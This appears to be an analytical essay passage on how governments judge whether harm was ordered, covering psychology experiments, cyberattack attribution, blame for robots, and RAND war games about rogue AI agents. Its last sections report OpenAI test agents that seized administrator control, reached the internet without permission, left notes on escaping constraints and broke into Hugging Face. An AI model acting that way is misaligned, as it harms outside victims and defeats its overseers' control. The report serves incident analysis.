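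Grammar may account for part of the disagreement. In *Syntax and intentionality*, Strickland, Fisher and colleagues (2014) asked about different people in the same ambiguous sentence. Time pressure made participants more likely to judge that the grammatical subject had acted intentionally, and less likely to judge that the object had. In "The captain bumped into the sailor", haste would make the captain seem more deliberate and the sailor less so. Haste would have affected both judgments in the same way if participants had assumed intention by default. If the effect carries over, B's duty officer might suspect an order more readily after reading "A's system shut the cranes" than after reading "the cranes collided with A's system". Researchers once reported another effect of wording, that a shooting seemed more intentional if a description said a man "was firing" his gun instead of "fired"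 it, but 12 direct attempts to repeat the result did not support it.

Rushing people is a questionable way to find out what they assume. *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* examines a related idea, that people naturally believe things in nature exist for a purpose. Two large online studies showed that hurried participants' answers could be explained by a greater willingness to accept false statements. The usual rules for excluding participants also left different kinds of people in the hurried and unhurried groups. The same could have happened with Rosset's sentences. Most house fires are accidents, so people who answer carelessly will call more of them deliberate even if they hold no general belief about human action.

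Other researchers replaced the sentences with videos of a finger pressing a key. They told viewers that sometimes the person pressed the key and sometimes a hidden mechanism pulled the finger down, though the mechanism did it every time. Viewers called the movement intentional in a little over 60% of trials, both in a laboratory and online, and giving them digits to memorise made no reliable difference. This rate suggests a bias only if viewers should have called the movement intentional half the time, and fingers usually move because people move them. Like B's officials, the viewers needed a base rate but had not been given one.

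Klein and colleagues tested a case closer to a harmful accident. Half of their 8,002 participants read that a man knocked over a tray of glasses and hurt a baby, and the other half read that the baby knocked over the tray and hurt the man. Participants rated how intentional the act was on a seven-point scale, giving the man 3.6 and the baby 2.7. They credited the more capable agent with more intention, much as Iran and China did when they argued that the American military was too competent to have acted by mistake. But even the man scored below the midpoint of the scale, so most readers evidently did not assume that he had done it on purpose.

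People also don't seem to see intention only in others' behaviour. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* describes two replications, with 46 and 817 participants, of a 1997 study in which people rated how intentional various behaviours were. Participants largely agreed with one another, and those who imagined themselves performing the behaviour gave higher ratings on average. These results don't support the theory that governments see other countries' actions as planned and their own as accidental.

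### Harmful side effects

In an experiment published in 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people whether a company chairman had intentionally caused a side effect of a new programme. In one version of the story, a vice-president tells the chairman that the programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care about the environment and only wants to make as much money as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. 82% of those who read this version said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. In another version, the programme helps the environment, which the chairman cares about just as little, and only 23% said he had helped it intentionally.

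Knobe's original comparison involved 78 people. Klein and colleagues repeated it with 7,982, using a seven-point scale, and found average ratings of 5.3 for the harm and 2.2 for the help. The effect was larger than in the original study and appeared in about 95% of the samples. Other researchers have found it in several cultures and in preschool children.

A's leaders closely resemble the chairman if they ordered the mapping knowing that their system sometimes overstepped. Going by Knobe's result, many people in B would in that case say that the leaders closed the port intentionally. If the leaders had no idea that the system could touch the cranes, the experiment can't be used to predict what people in B would say, because the chairman knew what would happen.

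It is also debatable whether Knobe's participants made a mistake. They knew exactly what the chairman was thinking and did not invent an order that nobody gave. Some philosophers would say that they used "intentionally" loosely, because he did not want the harm, while others think the ordinary concept covers harm that a person knowingly accepts. Similarly, the foreign ministers of A and B could agree on every fact about the shutdown but disagree about whether to call it intentional. The danger is that a minister in B who missed the details will later hear the word "intentional" and suppose that A's president picked the target.

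A failed replication is a reason not to stretch Knobe's finding into a claim that anger makes every harmful act look deliberate. In the original experiment, 44 participants thought a director had acted more intentionally when his video encouraged gay men to kiss in public than when it encouraged couples in general to do so. The researchers took this as a sign of unspoken disapproval. Klein and colleagues found no such difference among 7,117 people, whose average ratings for the two versions were 3.48 and 3.51. Perhaps many of these people did not disapprove, so the failure does not show that moral condemnation never matters.

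### Hostile intent and who sees it

Psychologists who study aggression in children have examined who is most likely to read malice into an unclear provocation. In a 1980 experiment by Kenneth Dodge, boys learned that another boy had ruined the puzzle they were working on. In some cases the other boy plainly meant to do it, in others he plainly meant no harm, and in the rest his intention was unclear. When it was unclear, boys with a reputation for aggression reacted as though he had done it on purpose, while the other boys reacted as though it had been an accident.

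Later studies have broadly confirmed that aggressive children see more hostility. A 2002 meta-analysis by Bram Orobio de Castro and colleagues pooled 41 studies with 6,017 participants. The correlation between aggressive behaviour and seeing hostile intent averaged 0.17, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Results differed widely between studies, and the link was strongest when researchers staged a real encounter instead of describing one. A larger 2019 meta-analysis of 111 studies also found a positive link.

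These studies compare people with one another, so they do not show that the average person sees too much hostility. Dodge's less aggressive boys gave the benefit of the doubt. By analogy, B's verdict on the port might depend on which minister is in charge, but a correlation of 0.17 among schoolchildren is a weak reason to expect it. The findings also concern Jervis's eighth hypothesis, about hostility, and not his ninth, about central planning, because a boy who thinks a classmate wrecked his puzzle out of spite is not judging whether somebody ordered the classmate to do it.

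### Seeing the members of another group as alike

George Quattrone and Edward Jones, who had run the Castro experiments, tested how far people generalise from one member of a group. In 1980 they showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a video of a student making an everyday choice, such as which music to listen to. They told some participants that he attended Princeton and others that he attended Rutgers, then asked what share of his fellow students would make the same choice. Participants tended to generalise more from a student at the other university than from one at their own. In the port case, B might see one aggressive captain in A's coastguard and decide that the whole coastguard was aggressive, but dismiss a similar captain of its own as a hothead.

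The outgroup homogeneity effect is the tendency to see other groups as more uniform than one's own. Brian Mullen and Li-tze Hu pooled the available research in 1989 and found the effect reliable but small. But members of minorities sometimes see their own group as the more uniform one, and the effect generally does not appear in groups that an experimenter has just created, for example by tossing a coin.

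Jervis blamed unfamiliarity, but the evidence for that is mixed. In 1981 Jones and two colleagues found that members of Princeton's eating clubs, where many undergraduates eat, saw their own club as more varied than others. But members who knew more people in another club did not see it as any more varied. Patricia Linville and colleagues reported in 1989 that students came to see more variety among their classmates as they got to know them over a semester. It may matter whether the observer sees people disagree or merely knows their names. For example, B's naval attaché could know 40 of A's officers socially without ever having heard two of them argue about a target.

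Even a strong homogeneity effect would differ from what Jervis described, because the members of a group can be alike without being centrally directed. A football crowd can share shirts, songs and opinions with no one in charge. If B saw A's officers as uniformly hostile, it might even excuse the shutdown, because any of them might have done it without an order.

### Seeing a group as a single mind

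The psychologist Donald Campbell coined the word "entitativity" in 1958 for the degree to which a collection of people seems to be a single thing. In a 2000 study, Brian Lickel and colleagues asked people in the United States and Poland to rate 40 kinds of groups. Families and sports teams scored high on entitativity, and strangers at a bus stop scored low. The best predictor of a group's score was how much people thought its members interacted. This is often a sensible way to judge, since people who work together every day can coordinate in ways that strangers mostly can't. A cyber command would presumably score high, and its members do usually act together, but B cannot tell from the rating whether they did so on the night the cranes stopped.

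Adam Waytz and Liane Young came closest to Jervis's idea in *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* (2012). They asked people to what extent various groups, including companies, had minds of their own, meaning that they could think, intend and plan, and to what extent the individual members had minds. The more mind participants saw in a group, the less they saw in its members. Participants also judged the groups they saw as having more mind to be more cohesive and more responsible for their collective actions.

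If B's officials think in the same way, then once they say that "A wants to strangle our trade", they may find it harder to imagine that a technician loaded the wrong file or an officer acted on a grudge. The link with responsibility could also lead people who hold A's government responsible for the port's closure to believe that its leaders wanted it closed.

The finding has two weaknesses as evidence for Jervis. A correlation between the ratings does not show which one causes the other. Also, some groups really are more centralized than others, so someone who thinks an army has a plan and a crowd does not may be right about both. The study cannot show the error Jervis describes, because Waytz and Young measured how people think about groups and had no correct answers to compare the ratings with.

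A direct test would be fairly simple. Two teams could play against each other, with each captain secretly ordering some moves and leaving the rest to the players. Everyone would then estimate how many of each team's moves its captain had ordered. If people overestimated the opposing captain's share more than their own captain's, even when both teams made equally harmful moves, the result would support Jervis. The experimenter could also test his explanation by varying how often players had watched the other team argue. None of the experiments above does all this.

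### From students to officials

Klein and colleagues had nearly 8,000 people on several continents judge the side-effect story, so the result for that story is hard to doubt. But even a sample that large does not show how cabinet ministers would judge real damage to a port, or what the participants would have said about a reckless general or a badly tested computer program.

Officials also have more time than the hurried participants in Rosset's experiment, who answered within seconds. Kennedy's advisers had several hours to think about the U-2, and B might have several weeks. If seeing a plan is a snap judgement that reflection corrects, a government with staff should soon abandon it. Correspondence bias may be harder to correct, since the readers of the essays showed it without needing to rush. Officials are also often overloaded, and a 1988 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues suggests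 that this could strengthen the bias. Participants watched a silent film of a nervous-looking woman, who they believed was discussing either embarrassing or pleasant topics. Those who also had to memorise the topics made less allowance for them when they judged how anxious a person she was.

Unlike a student reading a Castro essay, B's officials can also look for more evidence. They can intercept messages, examine A's code and question a defector. That should help if B's analysts use the evidence well, but it also gives them more material from which to build a story, and even experienced analysts may do so.

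In 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock repeated the essay experiment with essays about affirmative action, and told some participants that they would have to justify their impressions of the writer. Those who were told before they read the essay made proper allowance for the writer's lack of choice. Telling people afterwards made no difference. B's analysts know from the start that ministers will question them, so they may do better than a student who fills in an anonymous form. In later work Tetlock and his colleagues found that people who know what their audience thinks tend to shift towards its view, which would be a problem for an analyst whose prime minister has already publicly blamed A.

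## Surveys and war games: judging foreign incidents and machine failures

The port case involves both a foreign state and a machine, but researchers have mostly studied how people judge one or the other. Some describe a cyberattack to members of the public and ask which country did it, while others describe a robot that hurts somebody and ask who deserves the blame. War games combine the two, but they have few players, who cannot investigate anything themselves.

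### Naming a culprit for a cyberattack

In *Sound the alarm! Updating beliefs and degradative cyber operations*, Gomez (2019) ran several vignette experiments, in which people read a short invented scenario and answer questions about it. He based the scenario loosely on the dispute between China and several Southeast Asian states. Officials are hard to recruit, so he used people from an online panel that can screen by background. He told them how often states are behind cyber operations in general and how accurate investigators are when they name a culprit. Participants then estimated the probability that the suspected country was responsible.

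According to a note in the article, someone who followed Bayes' rule perfectly would have answered less than 14.3%. For example, suppose states carry out 4% of operations and investigators are right 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 operations, 40 come from states, and investigators correctly blame a state for 32 of them. They also wrongly blame a state for 192 of the other 960. A state is therefore guilty in only 32 of the 224 cases in which they blame one, or 14.3%. In Gomez's scenario, the base rate covered all states together, so the probability for one particular country was lower still.

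Participants did use the information, but the order in which they read it affected their answers. Gomez explains in a summary for the publisher that those who read about the investigators' accuracy first rated the probability that the suspected country was responsible noticeably above the general rate for states. He calls this a primacy effect, in which people rely more on what they hear first than on what comes later. Participants were also more likely to blame a country with a history of belligerence, despite information that pointed the other way.

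The effect of the order in which people learn facts is better evidence of bias than the effect of a country's reputation. A country that has often attacked its neighbours is more likely to be responsible for a new incident, so a careful analyst would also suspect it more. But two facts are the same evidence in either order. If B's prime minister hears first that investigators have traced the shutdown to A, and then that such systems often malfunction, he should be as suspicious of A as if he had heard the facts in the reverse order. Gomez's result suggests that he would be more suspicious.

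It is less clear whether the prime minister would stay suspicious. Psychologists call the habit of grabbing an early answer and then refusing to revise it "seizing and freezing", a phrase in the subtitle of *Past behavior and future judgements* (Gomez, 2019). The *Sound the alarm!* experiments did not explicitly test the freezing. B might have weeks to reconsider, so a first impression would matter much less if it faded.

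Inexperience may partly explain why people rely on old assumptions. In *Fear, Uncertainty, and Dread*, Gomez and Villar (2018) found that people without experience of cyber operations felt uncertain and fell back on ideas about cyberspace that might be wrong. This resembles Jervis's explanation, except that people are unfamiliar with the technology rather than the foreign government. The political scientist Ryan Shandler similarly says in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) that cyberattacks terrify people partly because they "don't know who's behind them". In *Bias and Misperception in Cyberspace*, Gomez (2020) argues more generally that the mental habits that affect foreign policy in the physical world should apply equally to cyberspace.

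A victim may also be more certain who the culprit is than a bystander with the same evidence. *Can you have it both ways?*, a study of attacks that nobody claims, attributes this to anger, which makes people feel certain, want someone to blame and process information less carefully. An experiment using a story about a terrorist attack gave some support to this explanation.

Comparing victims with bystanders is a good way to detect bias, because B's greater losses can justify a different response but not a different estimate of what happened. But the experiment was about who was behind a clearly deliberate attack, and a bombing probably makes people angrier than idle cranes do.

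Domestic politics also affects the answers. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* found that Americans were polarized about cyber threats, particularly the threat from Russia. Its experiments examined how people respond when partisan figures, intelligence agencies or independent organizations endorse a claim about who carried out an attack. In a 2017 survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Debak Das found that Americans supported a range of retaliatory measures more strongly when both parties backed the attribution, although American deaths raised support for airstrikes far more than bipartisan backing did. Someone who tells a pollster that Russia carried out an attack may be expressing party loyalty, so survey researchers, like historians who study leaders, cannot always tell whether people believe what they say.

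None of these experiments varied whether the attack was ordered, unauthorized or accidental. A participant who blamed "the country" might have meant its president or anyone there with a computer. The experiments are therefore evidence about how people decide which country an attack came from. Perception of centralization concerns a later step, whether they think that country's leaders planned it. The later step is the relevant one in the port case, because B already knows that the system was A's.

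### Whether officials and groups do better

Cabinet members' experience and their discussions with each other might correct mistakes that a lone member of the public would make. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, published in 2022 by Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne, tested the effect of discussion on three biases that can make people favour force: assuming that others act on purpose (the intentionality bias), thinking less of a proposal because a rival made it, and taking bigger risks to avoid a loss.

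In three large experiments, groups were as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Groups with a leader did not differ significantly from groups whose members decided as equals. Groups with more varied members were about as biased as the rest and slightly more prone to disagreement.

Discussion cannot remove an error that everybody shares. If ten ministers guess the probability that an incident was ordered, and some guess too high while others guess too low, their average may be close to the truth. If all ten guess 20 points too high, the average will be 20 points too high as well. A cabinet gains more from a member who has different information. In 1983 the State Department's Soviet specialists knew things about Soviet air defence that most of their colleagues didn't, but groups assembled for an experiment may not include any such specialists.

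The finding is also only partly relevant to Jervis's hypothesis, because a group with the intentionality bias could wrongly think that someone in A closed the port on purpose but still believe that a lone officer did it.

Officials may not differ much from the public in how they respond to new information. In another 2022 study, Kertzer pooled 162 pairs of results from experiments on both elites and ordinary people. The two groups generally reacted similarly to the treatments. Kertzer also found that many differences in their opinions come from the kinds of people who become elites, rather than from expertise.

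This makes surveys of the public more useful for predicting what cabinets will do, but similar reactions to a treatment are weak evidence that officials are as biased as everyone else. Suppose ordinary people think there is an 80% chance that the closure was ordered when a rival's system closes the port, and a 60% chance when an ally's does. Officials might say 50% and 30%. Both groups' estimates differ by 20 points depending on whose system it was, so an experiment would show them responding alike, even though the officials are much more willing to believe it was an accident.

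Some evidence also counts against treating the groups as interchangeable. Alex Mintz, Steven Redd and Arnold Vedlitz (2006) gave students and military officers the same counterterrorism exercise and found enough differences to warn that student samples are often inappropriate. Gomez's use of online participants is open to a similar objection. The most cautious reading is that officials may share the tendency, but that a percentage from a public survey is not a reliable estimate of what a cabinet will think.

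### Blaming the machine

If people blamed a machine for the harm it does, they might stop looking for a human culprit. Dawtry and Callan (2023) tested part of this idea in *Hazardous machinery*. In their first two studies, each participant read eight brief accounts of accidents in settings such as factories and hospitals. Half the accounts involved an "autonomous robot" and half a "machine", but the wording was otherwise the same. In one account, a sharp metal rod that the robot or machine was moving along a production line impaled a car worker's shoulder.

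Participants then rated the machine's agency, meaning mental abilities such as self-control, and how much blame it deserved. In the first study they also rated a human manager responsible for safety. The third study described a two-legged military robot with either basic or advanced abilities, and the level of human oversight differed between the two versions. A commanding officer ordered an operator to deploy the robot in a raid on a terrorist's compound. The robot fired its machine gun in circumstances the story left unclear, and a girl later died of her wounds.

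| Study | Participants | Comparison | Change in blame for the machine | Change in blame for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | "Autonomous robot" instead of "machine" | +0.29 | Manager +0.03 |
| 2 | 143 | "Autonomous robot" instead of "machine" | +0.35 | Not measured |
| 3 | 282 | Advanced instead of basic robot | +0.58 | Officer −0.01, operator −0.17 |

The changes are in points on a seven-point scale, and none of those for humans is statistically significant. The word "autonomous" raised ratings of agency by about 0.3 points in both of the first two studies, and this increase accounted for roughly half of the extra blame in the first. Participants did not have to imagine that the robots had feelings to blame them, since in the second study they rated the robots' capacity for emotion close to the bottom of the scale under either label.

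These effects on the machine are small compared with the blame that humans received. Even the advanced military robot scored only 3.5, below the midpoint of the scale. The officer who ordered its deployment scored 5.0, though nobody suggested that he wanted the girl to die.

The evidence that humans keep their share of the blame is good but not conclusive. In the first study, the plausible range for the change in the manager's blame ran from −0.08 to +0.15, which makes a large drop unlikely. But Dawtry and Callan told participants that the manager was "directly responsible" for employees' health and safety, so participants had hardly any reason to excuse him. The third study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, and could easily have missed a smaller one.

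Other researchers have found that people also blame the organizations behind a machine. In a 2015 survey experiment on autonomous weapons, James Igoe Walsh found that participants still held political and military leaders responsible for bad outcomes, but also blamed the weapons' designers and programmers. Dawtry and Callan describe a similar result from a 2016 study of self-driving cars, in which blame increased most for the manufacturer and the government when the car was autonomous. Participants blamed the self-driving car itself more than an ordinary car, but less than an ordinary car's driver. In the port case, B's public might direct its anger at the company that built A's system, but this would do little to calm the dispute if the company is closely tied to A's military.

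An algorithm doesn't seem to shield a human decision-maker from much blame either. Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy (2024) tested whether Americans blame a judge less for a bad decision when an algorithm recommended it, or more when the judge overruled the algorithm. Their two survey experiments supported neither idea. But judges make the final decision themselves, whereas A's leaders might first hear about the shutdown from the news.

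A 2024 study by Minjoo Joo suggests that the form of the question affects how much blame people assign to a company when its AI does wrong. Participants blamed the AI more when it had human details such as a name and a hobby. The company's share of the blame then fell if participants had to divide a fixed total between the AI and the humans involved, but not if they rated each party separately. Participants may have had much the same opinion of the company in both cases, but with a fixed total, blaming the AI more meant blaming someone else less.

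This difference matters when applying the robot findings to A and B, because the probabilities of competing explanations must add up to 100%, while blame has no fixed total. B can severely blame the AI, the officer who launched it and the president who approved it, all at once. But if B's analysts raise the probability of rogue AI from 10% to 40%, the other explanations must together lose 30 percentage points. That might mostly reduce the probability that A's leaders gave an order, or mostly reduce the probability of an ordinary software fault. The finding that a robot's autonomy does not reduce blame for the humans around it is therefore compatible with either more or less suspicion that A's leaders gave an order.

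None of these studies tested whether blaming a machine lowers suspicion of the state that owns it. Dawtry and Callan told participants in their first two studies that the harm was an accident, which gave them no reason to suspect that the manager wanted it. The word "autonomous" could lower suspicion of A's leaders by making it easier to believe that the system chose the port on its own. It could also make an attack seem purposeful, and officials who think machines carry out their operators' instructions would then look for a motive in A's cabinet.

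People may also apply their opinions of everyday AI to military AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. The belief that AI is beneficial was the strongest predictor of support, ahead of hawkish views on foreign policy. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people know little about military systems and so judge them by the AI they use in ordinary life. If the same is true of malfunctions, ministers who have seen their own AI fail will believe A's explanation more readily, as Jervis's theory also predicts. This is a guess, because the survey measured support for using military AI and didn't ask about malfunctions.

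### War games with autonomous machines

In 2020, before today's AI agents existed, the American research organization RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, in which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues describe an early war game about military machines. The game simulated a confrontation in East Asia involving the United States, Japan and China. Players put some of their systems in autonomous mode to signal resolve. At one point, autonomous systems responded to an unexpected event with force that the humans did not want. Wong and colleagues concluded that the speed of such systems could cause inadvertent escalation, and that machines might be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

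The game illustrates how a policy can lead to a malfunction. Players chose autonomous mode because it was threatening, and the machines did more than the players wanted. If A had boasted that no human could call off its mapping system, B could fairly treat the boast as policy, even if closing the port was not A's policy.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a newer RAND game called Robot Insurgency. The game is part of a series about crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match or exceed people at intellectual work. Players spend two hours as senior US officials advising the president. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

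In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks worldwide, but nobody tells the players who is responsible. Their suspects included China, terrorists and a rogue AI, and they discussed the most likely culprit in every run. Smith and colleagues don't report how many players suspected each, though they list possible Chinese involvement as part of the first key issue.

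The players' preferred response depended on the suspect. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for pre-empting Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they might want a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need to work quickly with China to lock down networks before the AI spread.

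They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking Beijing for access to its networks. When B compares the two kinds of mistake, it should therefore count the loss of A's help as part of the harm from punishing a malfunction, since A's engineers probably know better than anyone how to stop the system.

The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and neutralizing dangerous robots.

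Fear of further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive and preventive action. An uncontrolled AI may well strike again, so B could feel the strongest pressure to retaliate in this case. But retaliating against A's leaders would do the least good here, because it would not stop the AI.

In the second turn, set a week later, a briefing changed the players' minds. It confirmed that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's computer systems, where they had begun to take over factories. Players in all four runs then wanted to attack the AI, and their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital, and wished they already had a back channel to Beijing. They still worried that China or another state would take advantage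 of the crisis.

The briefing gave the players a conclusion, so the game cannot show what evidence would have persuaded them. In the port case, B would have A's word, some logs and whatever its own investigators found, and its ministers might disagree about all of it. The players evidently saw this difficulty, since they wanted a reliable way to trace the origin or owner of AI agents and more evaluation to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

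They were probably also more inclined than a real cabinet to suspect an AI, because they had come to an exercise about AGI and their first-turn choices included shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents. Smith and colleagues built the scenario around loss of control and made small changes to it between runs. The four runs are also a small part of RAND's work in this area. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND's centre has run hundreds of such simulations.

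A larger problem is that the players treated China and a rogue AI as separate suspects. In the port case, the system belongs to A even if it acted alone. If the briefing had said that the agents had escaped from a Chinese military laboratory, some players might have seen China as a careless owner whose help they needed, and others might have dismissed the escape as a cover story. Players did not face that choice in the four published runs.

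In war games, as in real crises, restraint is a poor guide to what people believe. Jacquelyn Schneider reviewed US Naval War College games from 2011 to 2016 and found that players seldom pressed for retaliation after a cyberattack on their own side. They may have doubted who was responsible, or they may have been sure but feared escalation.

### What a direct test would need

None of the surveys or games above describes harm by a rival state's AI and then varies the cause. A simple experiment could give all participants the story of the port and change only the cause of the shutdown. Some would read that A's leaders ordered it, some that an officer acted without approval, and some that the AI exceeded its instructions. If all three groups supported retaliation equally, they would be responding to the damage and ignoring who intended it.

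That experiment would show how people respond once they know the cause, but B has no reliable source to tell it the cause. A better test would give participants evidence and let them judge the cause themselves. They might learn that the system hit the port at its busiest hour, that A had offered some logs and that the same software had failed twice before. They would then estimate the probability of an order, an unauthorized act, an accident, a technical fault and rogue AI.

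The most useful comparison would be between a human subordinate and a machine. Half the participants would read that A blames a disobedient officer and half that A blames its AI, with everything else as similar as possible. The difference in their answers would show whether people find a malfunction easier or harder to believe than disobedience. Replacing the rival with an ally in some versions would help separate suspicion of a hostile government from a general belief that governments control whatever their forces do.

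Such a test would need many participants if the effect were small. A researcher would need about 140 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of the robot's abilities on blame in Dawtry and Callan's third study. If the effect were only 0.15 standard deviations, the median in the replications by Klein and colleagues, each group would need about 700. A researcher could recruit 1,400 members of the public online, but the four runs of Robot Insurgency included only 17 current or former officials in total.

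## Computer intrusions: whom victims suspected first, 1998 to 2026

Victims of computer intrusions often have to guess who was responsible. In a few cases the culprit later became known, so the victim's first suspicion can be compared with the truth.

In February 1998 someone broke into hundreds of American military and government computers while the United States was sending forces to the Gulf and threatening to bomb Iraq. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, reportedly told President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a real cyberwar, perhaps fired by Iraq. About three weeks after the first alarm, the FBI searched the homes of two teenagers in California. In March Israeli police arrested Ehud Tenenbaum, an 18-year-old who had mentored them. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise.

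The evidence against Iraq was thin. The crisis gave Baghdad a motive, but intruders often route their traffic through countries they have no connection to. The Pentagon also knew that teenagers could get into its computers, because a 16-year-old in London had broken into a US Air Force laboratory in 1994. Still, Hamre said "perhaps", and he had good reason to raise even an unlikely threat with American bombers about to fly. The United States did not attack Iraq over the intrusions.

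In the Pentagon's next big case, an investigation known as Moonlight Maze that also began in 1998, American officials traced a long series of intrusions to Russia and suspected its government. This time they were probably right, since researchers in 2017 linked the intruders' tools to a group widely thought to belong to Russian intelligence. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, a Russian general confirmed the intrusions when American investigators visited Moscow in 1999, and angrily blamed his country's intelligence services. Russian cooperation then abruptly stopped. If Kaplan is right, one part of the Russian state was running the operation while another was helping to investigate it.

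In 2014 intruders took contact details for 76 million households from the bank JPMorgan Chase. American officials considered whether the Russian government was retaliating for sanctions, but that October the FBI said it had no evidence of this. Prosecutors later charged a criminal group that wanted the data for stock fraud. The hacker was a Russian living in Moscow, so the officials who suspected Russia had the right country, but blaming its government would have been a mistake.

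All these intruders were people who meant to break in. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test broke into several victims' systems, although the agents' owners had not wanted them to attack anyone.

### What Hugging Face believed on 16 July

Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models attacked in July, disclosed the intrusion three days after it ended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) named no suspect, and as of 20 July the company had still not publicly attributed the attack to anyone, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*. But the disclosure made several claims about what sort of attacker was responsible, and OpenAI's admission on 21 July made it possible to check them.

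| What Hugging Face wrote | What it had to go on | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous AI agent system ran the intrusion from start to finish | More than 17,000 logged events | Correct |
| The system seemed to be built on a security-research tool | No details given | Close, since it was a test of hacking ability |
| An "attacker" was running a "campaign" | Stolen credentials and coordinated activity over a weekend | The agents coordinated among themselves, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face |
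| The model was jailbroken (a user had got round its safeguards) or open-weight (anyone can download it and run it without them) | Apparently, that commercial models refused even to analyse the attack | Neither, since OpenAI was testing its own models with reduced safeguards |

Hugging Face recognised within days that the intruder was an AI agent, although it had never handled such a case. But it wrote that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting, in which somebody directs agents to attack a victim. The company did not mention the possibility that nobody had directed this attack.

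The word "autonomous" can hide this difference, because it can mean either that no person chose each step or that no person wanted the attack at all. Hugging Face had evidence only for the first. After OpenAI's admission, NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that Hugging Face had suspected "an AI agent acting on its own", which readers could easily take to mean a rogue AI. Hugging Face's disclosure refers to "the attacker's agents", which means agents working for an attacker, not rogue ones.

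Hugging Face also said that its analysis had separated genuine impact from "decoy activity", a term that implies an intent to mislead. Its later reconstruction found that most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed. Some of the apparent decoys may have been failures, though Hugging Face did not say which actions it meant. The weekend timing could also have misled an investigator, because human attackers like weekends, when fewer defenders are at work. But OpenAI had launched batches of test agents on that Saturday and in the days before it.

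The victim's suspicion that the breach might have come from an open-weight model could have hurt people who had nothing to do with the attack. Axios noted at the time that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, and supporters of a ban could have cited the breach as a reason for it.

Reporting the breach to law enforcement was still reasonable, because somebody's software had stolen credentials and the police can investigate a theft without knowing whether anyone intended it. The company also wrote the disclosure for its customers, which gave it a reason to make the intruder sound formidable.

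Some of the evidence already pointed away from an ordinary criminal. According to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to hacking tests. These were a strange target for a thief, who could have looked for customers' private models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer, who noticed that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, it asked only for a simulation. A spy who wanted to stay hidden might be just as careful, so the datasets were the better clue. On 16 July Hugging Face was still working out what had been taken, and it may not have understood the datasets' significance.

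### How OpenAI learned of its role

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only to ask, as a customer, whether any of its own data had been affected. OpenAI's models were responsible for the intrusion, but the company thought it might be one of the victims. If Hugging Face had asked that day whether OpenAI's models were responsible, OpenAI would probably have said, truthfully, that it knew of no such thing.

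OpenAI set out the sequence in a technical report in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents misusing an internal service during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service | It revoked the agents' access and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
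| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | It did not detect the attack |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's disclosure had appeared the day before | It asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data were affected |
| 19 July | An alert revealed agents acting unexpectedly inside OpenAI's own systems | It saw no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected | It warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the attack |

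Only the last exchange told the two companies that they might be investigating the same incident. A week had passed since the attack ended.

Accounts differ on when the companies first spoke. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on an OpenAI conference talk, dates the customer inquiry to 16 July. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, relying on Reuters, says the companies apparently did not communicate until 20 July. Reuters' sources may not have counted a routine customer inquiry. In all three versions, OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents only after the victim had gone public.

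However, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission as early as May. Reuters reported that an agent had also left notes on how to escape the company's internal constraints, but Reuters could not establish whether this was connected to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these signals as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Jervis described governments whose subordinates know things that their leaders don't, and the same thing happened at OpenAI.

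In the port case, people in A's cyber command might likewise have seen the system misbehave weeks before A's sincere denial. Investigators in B who later found those warnings in A's files might conclude that A had known all along. They would be right that A had been careless, but an on-call engineer who lets a test continue has not decided to attack anyone.

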